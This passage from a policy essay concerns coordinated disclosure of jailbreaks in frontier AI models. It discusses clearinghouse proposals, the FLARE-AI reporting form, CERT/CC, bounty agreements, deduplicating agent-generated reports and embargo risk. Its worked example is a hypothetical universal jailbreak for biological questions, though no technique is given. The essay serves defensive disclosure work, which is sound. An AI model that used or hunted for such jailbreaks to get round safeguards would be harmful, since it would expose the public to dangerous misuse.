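In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check who submitters are, grade their findings by a common standard and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. When the embargo ended, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the companies support, and release figures on how long each model took to fix.

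CNAS proposes that the US government do much of this work, through CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials would also authorise public disclosure and meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would choose a response to suit the danger, from a patch to identity checks or a shutdown.

Government testers could handle classified evidence and would have the authority to make companies listen. But researchers abroad may not want to send their findings to the NSA, an American intelligence agency, and the NSA may find some jailbreaks useful for its own work. If officials control publication, a researcher could have to wait for the government instead of the company. An independent clearinghouse with a fixed embargo seems to protect publication better, provided it also informs the government early.

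The companies can share findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement, and they want the forum to publish how much its members use it. The agreement could spread a fix quickly, but it doesn't give outside researchers anywhere to send a finding or any say over publication. In June, Anthropic separately promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

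Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a single form that researchers can use to report flaws in any company's model. It has six required fields and up to 30 in total, while the forms they surveyed had 7 to 53. The software turns the answers into a standard report and suggests recipients, and the researcher decides where to send it. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that informing a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

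A FLARE-AI report can also go to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists will review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it among the affected companies. This is the closest thing to a working clearinghouse, and it helps that software companies already know CERT/CC. When it launched in July, though, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. CERT/CC also can't make a company treat a jailbreak as a flaw if the company has ruled jailbreaks out of scope.

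Any clearinghouse would also be an attractive target, because it would hold working jailbreaks that companies hadn't yet fixed. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports centrally. An organisation that grades findings and manages embargoes has to store the reports, so it would need security comparable to the companies' own.

### One finding and three companies

Suppose a researcher discovers a universal jailbreak for biological questions that works on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. At Anthropic, the researcher can send an email or apply for the bounty. At OpenAI, the obvious channel is the bounty, which means applying, waiting for acceptance and signing the agreement. At Google, the researcher can use a feedback button.

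The order of these reports matters because a researcher who signs OpenAI's agreement may no longer be allowed to tell Google about the same technique. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people to report a shared vulnerability separately to each affected company, but the company's biological bounty seems to forbid this without permission. A cautious researcher would contact all three companies before signing anything, but might then worry about losing rewards of up to $85,000.

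Suppose Anthropic blocks the jailbreak in a week, OpenAI takes a month and Google never answers. If the researcher has signed the agreements, publishing even a general account would require permission. Otherwise, publishing the technique would help anyone who wanted to use it on Google's model. Probably the public would hear nothing and Google's model would stay vulnerable.

The researcher would submit one report to a clearinghouse. Its staff would try the technique on all three models, have a specialist check the answers, and contact the companies on the same day with the same deadline. Anthropic's examples could help the other two train their classifiers, so the slowest company might need a week instead of months. After the embargo, the researcher could publish a general account and get credit for it.

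Disclosure is difficult when a company still hasn't fixed the jailbreak by the end of the embargo. Publishing an unfixed software flaw at least lets customers protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected program. But the people endangered by a jailbroken model usually aren't its users, so they have nothing to switch off. The clearinghouse should therefore publish the company's name, the severity of the jailbreak and how long the company has known about it, but keep the technique secret. This would put pressure on the company without helping attackers.

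### When agents send hundreds of reports

Software bounties have already had trouble with reports written by AI. The Internet Bug Bounty had temporarily stopped taking submissions by May (ThaiCERT, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, 2026). By July, GitHub had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). By October, Google had frozen its open-source bounty. Garland, in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (2026), blames poorly researched reports that make real flaws harder to find.

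An automated research agent may send a jailbreak programme reports that are all correct but mostly redundant. Suppose an agent sends a company 300 working jailbreaks in a week, and each takes a person two hours to check. Checking them all would take 600 hours, or a week's work for 15 full-time employees. If the 300 are variations on 12 techniques, checking one example of each technique would take 24 hours.

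Someone has to work out which reports belong together, and checking whether the same fix stops two attacks is more useful than comparing their wording. The company could train a classifier on one group of jailbreaks, rerun the jailbreaks from the other reports against it, set aside those that no longer work, and examine the rest next.

Bounty programs should also pay only once for several flaws that share a cause, which is Anthropic's general policy. If Anthropic paid $35,000 for every differently worded jailbreak, someone with an attack algorithm that cost $330 to run could earn about a hundred times that on each run.

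Reproducing a jailbreak can also take many attempts, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. According to Brown and Jaycox, when Google staff can't reproduce a reported attack, they can't tell whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts. At a 1% success rate, they would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. At a 50% success rate, five attempts give a 97% chance.

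OpenAI requires prompt injections in its public bounty to work at least half the time, which makes them quick to check. A similar rule for jailbreaks would exclude some dangerous ones, since an automated attacker can easily try 300 times. It would be better to require the sender's agent to repeat the attack and report the exact model version and the number of attempts and successes. The company could then decide how many attempts its own check needs.

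Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy covers the reverse situation, in which its own AI finds flaws in other people's software. Under the policy, a human researcher generally confirms each finding, Anthropic discloses in the report if AI found the flaw, and it tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Jailbreak researchers could follow the same rules. Most of the sorting would then fall to the person running the agent, who can limit the number of reports, instead of the company receiving them.

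After removing duplicates, staff have to decide what to fix first. They need to know how severe each jailbreak is and whether the technique is already public. A moderately severe jailbreak that is spreading online may deserve attention before a worse one that only its finder knows about. Longpre and colleagues found that only the CERT and Google forms include a question about whether the technique is public.

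Agents also make long embargoes riskier. To use invented rates, if there is a 20% chance each month that someone else finds the same jailbreak, the chance over a three-month embargo is 49%. At 50% a month, it is 88%. If rediscovery becomes that common, a company that uses the whole three months will often be fixing a jailbreak that attackers already have.
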